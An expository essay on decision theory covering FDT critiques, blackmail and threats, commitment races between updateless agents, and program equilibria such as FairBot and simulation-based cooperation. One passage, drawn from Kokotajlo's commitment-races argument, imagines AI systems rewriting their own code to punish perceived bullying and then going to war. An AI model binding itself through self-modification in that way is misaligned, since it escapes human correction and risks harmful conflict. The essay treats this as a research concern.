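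The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more general version of this objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what the world is like and what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle in a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her choice and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and a note explains that the predictor expected her to take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody else will learn what she did.

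Under FDT, she should take the left box and burn. If her decision procedure outputs "left", there is almost certainly no bomb and she saves $100. That saving outweighs the tiny chance of death unless she would pay more than 100 trillion trillion dollars to avoid burning.

One reply is that Bomb shows only the worst outcome of a good policy. MacAskill quotes the researcher Abram Demski, who says FDT should do well by expected utility "with respect to the prior for the decision problem". A commenter on the essay adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it, and judge them by all the results of that process. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take the left box, about one burns and the rest save $100 each.

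MacAskill objects that this standard would have people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone's prior is that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He thinks she should clearly order hummus. According to the comment, the best policy by her prior is to order whichever she turns out to like. An updateless agent therefore responds to evidence in the way that looked best before the evidence came in.

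Another commenter points out that the story doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, an updateless agent can take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb. In the rare case of an error, she pays $100 and lives. FDT gives its alarming answer only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

These replies don't settle whether to judge the act or the policy. Schwarz agrees that, averaged over a population, selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents. But he prefers to compare the theories across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and on that comparison CDT agents usually do better. He thinks neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. One defender of FDT suggested that the person facing the blackmailer might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction,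 and that her choice determines whether this is so. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

The objection also applies when the prediction was made long ago. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, describes a predictor who finds everyone in the world asleep and wakes only the people he predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later. According to FDT, a person who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg. Her willingness to do so is probably why she was woken, but she would keep what she gained from it even if she refused now.

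MacAskill also questions how often FDT would recommend refusing. A predictor can go by nationality, without modelling anyone's reasoning, if, say, Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. An FDT agent ignores this correlation, just as she ignores a gene for boldness. By the same logic, she should pay a blackmailer who chooses victims by nationality, since her refusal would not have deterred him. MacAskill finds it implausible that a small change in how a predictor works could reverse what an agent should do.

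The threshold calculation partly answers this. As fewer threateners respond to Ann's reasoning, s rises, and when it reaches 10% she is indifferent between the two policies. A small change in s near that point reverses her choice but hardly affects her expected loss. However, the calculation assumes that she can tell how far a given blackmailer's decision depends on her reasoning, and FDT still lacks an accepted way to measure that.

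### FDT as a theory of commitment

MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately, each by its consequences. He calls this approach global CDT. On this view, paying can be the right act even when the right disposition is to refuse. If an agent with that disposition is threatened anyway, its refusal is an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition.

Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants. In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin them both than pay, refusing is his best act even under CDT, and Stormy has no reason to approach him. In Ann's case, pride worth more than 90 to her would be enough, and it would protect her against anyone who could see it. But she would also refuse when s was well above 10%, where an FDT agent would pay.

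FDT can also be read as a theory of what to commit to. On this reading, an agent should make the commitments that look best before anyone predicts her, and then keep them. This removes much of the strangeness of refusing a threat that will be carried out. It isn't puzzling that a driver without a steering wheel goes Straight into a crash, and the crash doesn't show that it was foolish to throw the wheel away. Similarly, if Ann loses 5 on average by refusing and 10 by paying, committing to refuse is worthwhile even though she occasionally loses 100.

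The two sides can then agree about agents who have bound themselves, but they still disagree about an agent who never did. Soares and Fallenstein hold that she should act as she would have committed to act. A causal decision theorist can answer that a commitment she never made gives her no reason to suffer now.

The reading also requires that people be able to bind themselves by making a resolution. If Ann would give up her resolution when she saw the timer, she has made no commitment, and a good predictor will know it. Even if people can bind themselves this way, the reading doesn't justify everything FDT recommends. In Retro Blackmail, for example, the researcher took his copy before the system had a chance to commit. Schwarz describes a man who is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. He values his own existence and believes that his father faced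 the same choice and followed FDT. FDT recommends that he have children, because if it recommended otherwise, he would probably not exist. But no commitment of his own could have influenced his father.

### Threats and offers

An agent that refuses threats needs some way to recognize them. In the opening example, Ann and Bob are in effect bargaining over how much she will pay him not to press the button. Once the threat is in place, both do better if she pays than if he presses it, just as a buyer and a seller both gain from a sale.

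Most attempts to separate threats from ordinary bargaining compare the options with a default, meaning what would have happened otherwise. In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a blackmailer offers his victim two options that are both worse than the default, whereas in ordinary bargaining the default is worse than the options on offer. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a legal test under which a threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have occurred had no threat been possible. Bob's threat is contrived, since he would never spend $500 to destroy Ann's money if he couldn't use the button to get something from her. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell a lamp for less than it cost him is giving a warning, because he would keep the lamp anyway.

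Hard bargaining is more difficult to classify. Suppose a house is worth $15,000 to its owner, and he refuses an offer of $16,000 hoping to get $19,000. He would have accepted if he couldn't hold out for more, so his refusal looks contrived. A union's threat to strike may be contrived too, yet many people think it legitimate. People also often disagree about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviets could point out that the United States had stationed missiles in Turkey. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of laws that punish people who fail to help in an emergency. If the default is that selfish people don't help, these laws count as extortion, even though most people benefit from them.

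An FDT agent can avoid part of this difficulty, because she doesn't need to decide whether a demand counts as a threat. Suppose a plumber asks for 10 to stop a leak that would do 100 of damage. If the pipe would have burst anyway, she pays, just as a driver steers round a fallen tree. If the plumber broke it because he predicted that she would pay, she has reason to refuse, although the demand and the damage are the same.

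This reply works best when refusing would leave Ann as well off as if she had never met the other party. In a negotiation over a house, a policy of refusing every hard bargain may lose her good deals as well as bad ones, so she must decide how much of the gain from a sale to insist on. The seller may see her demand as a threat, and could adopt a policy of refusing it.

### Threateners who ignore refusals

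So far, s has been fixed, but threateners can choose their policies too. If Ann pays whenever s is above 10%, threateners as a group gain by raising s above that level, because she then pays them all. For example, enough of them could build machines that threaten everyone and never check who pays.

With Bob's costs, threatening everyone is profitable only if more than a third of the targets pay. If fewer pay, he loses money, and s should fall if threateners respond to their losses. Refusal therefore protects people better when it is common. But each person who refuses bears the full loss from refusing, while the benefit of discouraging threateners goes mostly to others, so a selfish CDT agent would rather let someone else refuse.

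An updateless agent may also have a reason not to make threats. Before it knows its position, it may think it is as likely to be a victim as a threatener. Since carrying out a threat hurts both sides, it would prefer that nobody made any. If its decision is closely enough linked to those of other agents, it may refrain from extortion even when it later finds that it is in a position to threaten. The argument fails if the agent's prior already leads it to expect to be the stronger party, or if its potential victims reason quite differently from it.

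A threatener can also use the argument for refusal. Ann reasons that if she never pays, Bob will predict this and leave her alone, but Bob can reason that if he always carries out his threats, Ann will predict this and pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when both can read each other's source code, and leaves open whether better prediction would help the threatener or the victim. If Ann is updateless, she might even ignore evidence that Bob's threat is credible, since responding to it would encourage him to produce it. But if Bob is just as determined to ignore evidence that she will refuse, he will press the button and both will lose.

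## Why can two updateless agents end in deadlock?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described two people on a desert island who can each see exactly what kind of person the other is. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can make the other work for him as a slave. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since his master gains nothing from a threat that will fail. Later the master forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave refuses, so the master carries out his threat and both die.

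The slave could escape only because his master had not thought ahead. The master could have declared earlier that he would keep threatening even people who ignore threats. But a slave who had already become someone who ignores threats would have ignored that declaration too. Each needs to commit before the other does, and if both commit, the bomb goes off.

### The argument for a race

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) sets out the general argument. It concerns agents, such as CDT agents, that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts, regardless of how their options came about.

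Such agents exploit others by making threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating. They also yield to credible threats, as CDT agents do. Concern for reputation often hides both tendencies, but it doesn't prevent exploitation when the stakes are too high or reputation matters too little.

When two updateless agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does. "First" refers to the order in which they learn about each other (the logical time described in an earlier section), not to clock time. An agent yields to the commitments it has learned about, so it does best to make its own before it learns of any. But if it commits that early, it also knows less about everything else when it commits.

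Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass a growing pot of money or take the larger share and end the game. Both would gain from many passes, but each wants to end the game just before the other does. Likewise, all agents would gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

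Two updateless agents can deadlock if each commits without knowing what the other has committed to and their commitments clash, as with the buyer and seller whose binding letters crossed in the post. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

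The Nash solution is the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose Ann and Bob have $100 to divide and Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $66.67 and Bob $33.33, which is two-thirds of the most that each could use. If Ann insists on the second division and Bob on the first, their demands add up to $116.67, and each sees the other as a bully even though both asked only for what they thought was fair.

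Kokotajlo argues that the race to commit first pushes agents to commit before they are capable enough to foresee a deadlock and choose better commitments. He worries mainly about AI systems because they could bind themselves by editing their own code, which people can't do. As an example, he describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have made any commitment she liked. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he couldn't make the resolution binding.

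### When committing early pays

Suppose Ann can bind herself to go Straight now, before she learns anything about Bob, or she can wait. Let r be the probability that Bob has already committed to Straight just as blindly. If he hasn't, he will notice her commitment and swerve. If she waits, she will find out what he has done. She will swerve if he has committed, and otherwise both will swerve. Then:

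- Committing earns 4(1 − r) + 0r, which is 4 − 4r.
- Waiting earns 3(1 − r) + 1r, which is 3 − 2r.

Committing is better when r is below 1/2. If Ann and Bob each believe that r is 0.3, each expects 2.8 from committing and 2.4 from waiting, so both commit and crash.

A worse crash lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. If each driver's payoff from a crash is −10 instead of 0, committing has an expected payoff of 4 − 14r and is better than not committing when r is below 1/12. Two drivers who each think the other is very unlikely to have committed will therefore still both commit and crash.

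The threshold rises if Ann expects Bob to commit while she waits, because waiting then gives her 1 whatever he has done so far. The table shows how large r can be before committing is no longer better than waiting.

| If Ann waits and Bob has not yet committed | Crash worth 0 | Crash worth −10 | Crash worth −98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 50% | 8.3% | 1% |
| Bob commits and Ann swerves | 75% | 21% | 2.9% |

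The expectation of a race is therefore a further reason to join it.

Ann and Bob crash at r = 0.3 because their beliefs are wrong, but accurate beliefs would not prevent every crash. If half of all drivers commit blindly and everyone knows it, committing and waiting are equally good, and drivers crash as often as in the mixed equilibrium. If a crash is worth −10 instead, the two are equally good when one driver in twelve commits, and one meeting in 144 ends in a crash. Ann could avoid these crashes by finding out about Bob before she commits, but she would lose the advantage of committing first.

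Since a commitment works only if the other side learns of it, one critic suggested wearing a blindfold. If Bob knows that Ann can't see him, he gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel, and if both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to do so. Kokotajlo answered that a blindfold is itself a commitment. Ann binds herself to act on what she already believes, and Bob can still see her and adapt. If both wear blindfolds, they are playing ordinary Chicken and may still crash.

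Another suggestion was to build exceptions into the commitment, such as "I will go Straight unless I meet a driver who has promised X". This helps, but Ann needs time to work out which exceptions to allow. While she is thinking, she may realize that some drivers will go Straight whatever she decides. If she makes an exception for them, she has yielded to the drivers she wanted to deter.

### Why updateless agents are back where they started

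An updateless agent's policy may already be to go Straight whatever the other driver does, so it does not need to throw its steering wheel out of the window to commit itself. A CDT driver who can tell this swerves. Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) describes UDT as an attempt to have the option of moving first in every game, so that everyone else must react.

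Now suppose that Ann and Bob are both updateless. Each chooses between going Straight regardless and responding to what the other does. Assume that if both respond, they both swerve and get 3 each. If only one responds, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go Straight regardless, they get nothing. These are the payoffs of the original game, but the drivers now choose policies instead of moves.

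DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an agent weakens its own bargaining position if it lets its demand depend on the other's demand. If two updateless agents both avoid this, they are "basically back to playing a game of simultaneous Chicken." The more probability an agent's prior assigns to the other swerving, the more reason it has to go Straight.

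The resulting deadlock is harder to break than one between CDT agents. A CDT driver swerves if she sees at the last moment that the other driver won't. Two updateless drivers may both see that a crash is coming and still drive straight ahead, because each had adopted a policy of not swerving even if she saw this.

If Ann and Bob had the same prior and decision procedure and both knew it, they could reason as copies and swerve. DiGiovanni objects that nothing guarantees they have the same prior. Ann may start out believing that 80% of drivers respond to what they see, while Bob believes 90% do. By the calculation above, both go Straight regardless. Each may think the other's prior is a mistake, but neither has agreed to be bound by the other's opinion.

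Demski connects this to the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own position in society. An updateless agent can coordinate with its later selves because they all go back to the same prior. Different agents have no guarantee of sharing a prior. As Demski writes, "You can't tell what veil everyone else stepped behind". People usually agree about many things because they have learned from the same world, so if they set aside what they have learned, they lose this reason to expect agreement.

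Demski therefore thinks that two UDT agents would compete to be the first to choose a policy, in "a race to make the most uninformed decision." To shape the other's policy, each agent must consider how that policy depends on its own, which is harder than choosing a single move. But each must also decide quickly, and in a simple, predictable way, so that the other takes its policy as given.

Agents that follow other decision theories also face simultaneous choices, but they can learn from how similar games have gone. Learning from experience doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Mathematical results known as folk theorems show that repeated games have a great many equilibria, including very bad ones, and Demski knows of no decision procedure that reliably avoids the bad ones.

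### Learning and bargaining power

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these questions, sees the race as one case of a general trade-off between learning and bargaining power. He begins with Counterfactual Mugging, a problem in which someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they pay you $1,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. After heads, a CDT or EDT agent refuses because it has nothing to gain by paying, whereas an updateless agent pays.

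The coin can also be a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that expects to play this game has a reason not to let its choice depend on that digit, but the digit might be useful for something else. Soto argues that agents face the same trade-off with any information. If they act on it, they can respond better to the world, but they may lose what they would have gained by acting as though they didn't know it.

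In Chicken, the information is the other driver's policy. If Ann learns it and makes her best response, she never crashes, but Bob can then make her swerve by going Straight. If she ignores it, he can't control her, but they may crash. She faces this problem even if she can't see him, because she can learn something about him just by thinking about what drivers in his position tend to do. Soto imagines an agent that has only vague opinions about its opponent. The agent notices this problem, worries about what more thinking might reveal, and immediately commits to being aggressive.

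Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to act on. If Ann's decision about which facts to use depends on the facts, Bob can influence that decision too. Otherwise, she has fixed her policy without them, as an updateless agent would.

It isn't clear which kind of agent would do better over time. Soto compares an aggressive updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on favorable odds. It wins a lot when others yield but loses heavily when they don't. An agent that adapts is more like a cautious gambler who survives longer, although others may exploit it until it has little left. Many possible agents fall between the two, updating on some things and not others, and Soto thinks it unlikely that highly capable agents would all settle on the same mixture.

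### Would good reasoners race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *Functional Decision Theory*, argues that information does not harm updateless agents. On his account, an updateless agent responds to new facts in the way its past self would have wanted. If the best policy is to ignore a fact, the agent can know the fact and still ignore it, so it doesn't need to stay ignorant. The only exception is when an opponent punishes the agent simply for knowing something, and such an opponent should lose by doing so.

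Yudkowsky also thinks that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to a rival that seems committed. Committing early works because the other side gives in. He would refuse unfair demands often enough that a rival gains no more by making them than by making fair ones, however early the rival committed. If most agents did this, nobody would gain by hurrying to commit. A later section examines this policy.

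His optimism also comes from how he came to develop timeless decision theory. He doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so he looked for a way they could do better. He recommends the same doubt about the claim that whoever moves first in logical time must get $9 out of $10, especially if the argument implies that the weaker reasoner wins.

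Soto accepts the point about information but says his trade-off concerns whether an agent's actions should depend on a fact, not whether the agent should know it. Even if Ann knows that Bob is about to go Straight, she still needs a policy for that situation, and the best policy depends on what other drivers are like. Updateless agents with different priors will disagree about which policy is best and may crash.

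Soto also doubts that refusing unfair demands solves the problem. Yudkowsky's policy gives others a reason to adopt his idea of fairness, provided they adapt to him. But another agent could find out what Yudkowsky considers fair and punish him more the further his standard is from its own, which would give him the same kind of reason to adopt that agent's standard. Yudkowsky answers that he expects capable agents to play in a way that doesn't reward attempts to go one level higher, and that he would refuse to give way to anyone who tried. Soto replies that refusing still harms whoever refuses, and asks why most capable agents should share Yudkowsky's intuition about which policies are reasonable.

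The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is also questionable. Two players who both expect to defect agree that mutual cooperation would be better, and only need a way to achieve it. DiGiovanni distinguishes such cases from bargaining problems, in which the players want different outcomes. Neither driver in Chicken can get more than 3 without making the other worse off, so a driver who hopes for 4 may see mutual swerving as a concession.

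Soto adds that greater intelligence may not help. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of yourself. Smarter bargainers may find better ways to reach agreement, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. Greater intelligence would help only if it improved their ability to agree faster than their ability to gain an advantage.

Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, says he has thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's response to one game into a general decision theory, even informally, and thinks the best agents can do may be a messy mixture of racing and cooperating. Yudkowsky is confident that a good solution exists, but agrees that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve. He says he meant to describe what a solution must look like, not to claim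 that he had derived one.

Kokotajlo's later view lies between these positions. He agrees that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably handle commitments well, but isn't confident that the AI systems people build will do so from the start. He also sees reasons for hope. Evolution and culture have given people a sense of fairness and a dislike of being exploited, and if many agents have such defenses, aggressive commitments will lead to damaging fights. An agent might also keep thinking about bargaining in general but put off thinking in detail about what particular opponents will do.

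DiGiovanni objects that the would-be exploiters can use the same argument. They may reason that compromising would lose them bargaining power, and so commit to never settling for a fair share. Kokotajlo replies that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, any more than a rock can, but agrees that others may still hurt it. Resisting exploitation is worthwhile only if opponents who would do this are rare enough, and an agent that hasn't looked at its opponents has to judge this from its prior.

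### Acting on calculations but not on observations

One participant in these discussions suggested that an agent should update on everything it can calculate, but not on what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it doesn't commit early to escape the results of its own reasoning. It still pays in Counterfactual Mugging with a coin toss, because the outcome is an observation. It would lose money if the toss were replaced by a digit of pi, which the agent can calculate, but the participant thought such cases rare enough to accept the loss.

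A commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* described a simple agent of this sort. For each move, the agent searches for the highest payoff it can prove the move will guarantee, then makes the move with the best guarantee. In Chicken, swerving guarantees at least 1, while going Straight guarantees more only if the agent can prove the other driver will swerve. So it swerves unless it finds such a proof. Two of these agents both swerve and get 3 each. Against a driver who never swerves, the agent gets 1 instead of crashing.

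Another commenter pointed out that a human who knew such an agent could simulate her would go Straight, and the agent would swerve. It avoids deadlock only by letting her win, like the agent in Slepnev's number game.

Soto also suggests that there may be no sharp line between what an agent calculates and what it observes, although he grants that this might not matter in practice. He worries more about agents that refuse to follow the rule. If everyone else acts on what they calculate, a driver who refuses to can make them all swerve. If enough drivers reason this way, the race begins again. The proposal works well if nearly everyone adopts it, but an agent deciding whether to adopt it can't assume that others will.

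### What open-minded updatelessness repairs

Some bad commitments come from failing to think of a possibility. An agent that never thought of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, for example, can't have planned for an opponent who considers it fair. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a version of updatelessness for such agents. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had if it had thought of this possibility at the start, and follows the policy that looks best from that prior.

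They illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which Bob predicts Ann perfectly and moves first. A normal Bob swerves if he predicts that she will go Straight regardless, and otherwise goes Straight. A "crazy" Bob always goes Straight. In their version, Ann gets 0 if she wins, −1 if she gives way and −10 if they crash. If c is her prior probability that Bob is crazy, a policy of always going Straight is worth −10c, and a policy of swerving when he goes Straight is worth −1. She should therefore refuse to swerve if c is below 1/10. (With the payoffs used elsewhere in this text, she should refuse if c is below 3/4.)

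Suppose Ann has never considered that Bob might be crazy. She plans to go Straight whatever he does, and expects him to swerve. When he goes Straight instead, the possibility occurs to her. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan, and they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given at the outset to Bob being crazy. At 50%, going Straight is worth −5, so she swerves. At 5%, it is worth −0.5, and she still refuses to swerve. She only adds a possibility she had overlooked and, unlike a CDT agent, does not treat Bob's move as evidence that he is crazy.

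A normal Bob can exploit this by going Straight if he foresees that doing so will make Ann think of crazy drivers and swerve. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps its old policy whenever a revision would make it exploitable, but then Ann crashes into the Bobs who really are crazy. They show that no version can always both avoid exploitation and follow the best policy by the revised prior. They prefer the exploitable version, because Ann would have accepted this risk if she had known about crazy drivers from the beginning.

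Kokotajlo objected that the race could start again over what agents become aware of. If outrageous behavior makes others revise their priors and then yield, agents have a reason to behave outrageously before their rivals do. The reply was that a fully aware Ann with the same prior would also have yielded, so being open-minded leaves her no worse off than being fully aware. This defends Ann's choice well, but Bob still has an incentive to commit early.

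Demski defends a broader kind of open-mindedness in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagines that the person in Counterfactual Mugging comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An agent with a fixed prior pays forever, for the sake of a world in which the coin landed the other way. Demski also imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards who reward anyone disposed to act on new information. On Earth, that agent may refuse to pay even once, because of lizards that don't exist. An agent needs a prior that covers many strange possibilities to learn about an unfamiliar world, but if it never updates, any of those possibilities can distort its behavior.

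As one remedy, Demski considers having the agent update on each fact after a delay, so that it stays updateless about recent events but accepts older ones as settled. If a driver crashed many times because her prior underestimated how many others were stubborn, she would eventually stop relying on that prior. The objection is that an agent that updates at all has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answers that this assumes the agent trusts its original prior, and that real agents are still working out which prior they should endorse. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short definition that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

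Open-mindedness could prevent the war between Kokotajlo's two AI systems if they fight only because neither had thought of the other's idea of fairness. DiGiovanni grants this, but thinks the fundamental problem is that two agents may have considered every relevant possibility and still have different priors, each of which makes an aggressive demand look worthwhile. Open-mindedness then can't stop both from going Straight, because neither has anything new to become aware of.

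An open-minded agent may also have a reason to become stubborn. Macé and colleagues note that other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate than one that can change, which makes the fixed policy a more effective commitment. If Bob can work out a stubborn driver's policy but not an open-minded one's, Ann may do better by becoming stubborn before he studies her. Bob has the same reason to do so before she studies him.

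## Can agents that read each other's programs settle the game?

Suppose Ann and Bob each write a computer program to choose a move for them. They hand in their programs at the same time, and each program receives the other's text before it chooses. Game theorists call this a program game. The payoffs are still those of Chicken. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by handing in a different program while the other's stayed the same.

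*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds that might play such a game. Each has $10,000 left and uses an open-source AI system to decide how to spend it. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both fight global warming, each gets 40,000, but either could get 50,000 by switching alone to its own streets. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the funds could cooperate if each made its donation depend on what the other's program would do.

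### Recognizing a copy

McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. Tennenholtz reintroduced it in 2004 and coined the term "program equilibrium". In Chicken, the corresponding program swerves against an exact copy and otherwise goes Straight. If Ann and Bob both submit it, both swerve and get 3. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program goes Straight and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so both swerving is an equilibrium here, although it isn't one when the drivers choose moves directly.

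A CDT agent can use this program too, as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out. Bob's program reads Ann's before it chooses, so Ann causes his to swerve by handing in the right program. She doesn't need to believe in any other link between their choices.

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) nevertheless finds CDT inadequate for describing programs that reason about each other's code. A program gains from cooperating because the other program has already read its code. These two views are about different agents, the programmer and the program. The programmer can follow CDT. But a program that followed CDT during the game would go Straight once it had worked out that the other would swerve, and the other program could learn this by reading its code. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge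 that program games leave open how the running program should reason.

The copy-checker is very fragile, because a single extra space in Bob's version means the two programs no longer match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players would then get 1, but in Chicken they crash. Ann can't fix this by having her program swerve against programs that don't match, because Bob could then hand in one that always goes Straight.

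Looser tests of a program's text are easy to fool. In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Running the other program

Ann's program could instead run Bob's and then copy its move. This works if only one program does it. If both do, Ann's program runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, which runs Bob's again, and neither ever produces a move. The drivers who each planned to match the other had the same problem.

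*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) proposes a small change that keeps the programs from simulating each other forever. In Chicken, the changed program swerves immediately with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, they start a chain of simulations, each with a 1% chance of being the last. The chain contains 100 programs on average and exceeds 500 less than 1% of the time. The last program swerves, the one that ran it copies the move, and so on back to the start, so both drivers swerve.

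If Bob hands in a program that always goes Straight, he wins one time in a hundred and otherwise crashes, for an average of 0.04. If his program goes Straight only some of the time, Ann's does so about as often, and the calculation in an earlier section shows that he does best if his program never goes Straight. Bob can't write a program that behaves well only in simulations, because it receives the same input there as in the real game. Two of Oesterheld's programs are therefore in equilibrium, even if one has extra spaces in its code. Oesterheld compares the design to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

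With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many rounds of simulation to run, and passes a shortened version of it to the programs it simulates. The simulations then end with probability 1, but their average running time can still be infinite unless the programs store results instead of recalculating them.

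Without shared random numbers, programs of this kind can't support every agreement. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. If only one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, who enforces an even split of 9 each. Suppose one pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time, using its own random numbers. The other two programs can get different results when they simulate it, so they can't reliably hire the lawyer together when it actually defects. The defector then averages more than the 10 pieces he would get if everyone cooperated. Chicken has only two players, and Oesterheld's simpler program is enough to make both swerve.

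### Proving what the other program will do

A program can also avoid endless simulation by looking for a proof about the other program instead of running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one such program, FairBot. In Chicken, FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will swerve against it. It swerves if it finds one and goes Straight otherwise.

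Two FairBots both swerve when they play each other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. They seem bound to crash, since each swerves only if it can prove that the other will. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, without giving hints, all of them got it wrong at first.

The notation □P means "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), it also proves P. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all its own proofs can be trusted.

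Let A be the statement that Ann's FairBot swerves against Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's swerves against Ann's. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By the design of the programs, □A → B and □B → A.
2. If there is a proof of "A and B", there is a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. By steps 1 and 2, □(A and B) → (A and B), and the system can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

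Both programs therefore find the proof they are looking for. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev. Their version puts no limit on the length of a proof, but Critch showed that programs also cooperate when they search only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough. Such a search always ends. The two programs can have different limits and be written in different programming languages.

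Two FairBots are in equilibrium in Chicken. If Bob submits a program that goes Straight instead, no sound system can prove that it swerves, so Ann's FairBot goes Straight too and Bob gets 0. In Chicken, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, refusing to be exploited leaves Ann with 1 less than she would get by swerving.

FairBot and Oesterheld's program can also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld discusses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Suppose Ann uses FairBot and Bob uses the simulation. His program is certain to swerve if hers does. A proof that hers swerves would therefore give a proof that his does, which would make hers swerve. By Löb's theorem, her program does swerve. Cooper and colleagues see a practical drawback in proofs, however. It may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do, while simulating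 it only requires running it.

The argument from Löb's theorem does not depend on swerving being the better outcome. With Swerve and Straight exchanged, the same four steps show that two programs crash if each goes Straight when it finds a proof that the other goes Straight, and otherwise swerves. This is surprising because such a program sounds more lenient than FairBot, since it swerves by default. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) presents a series of such surprises, along with ten open problems.

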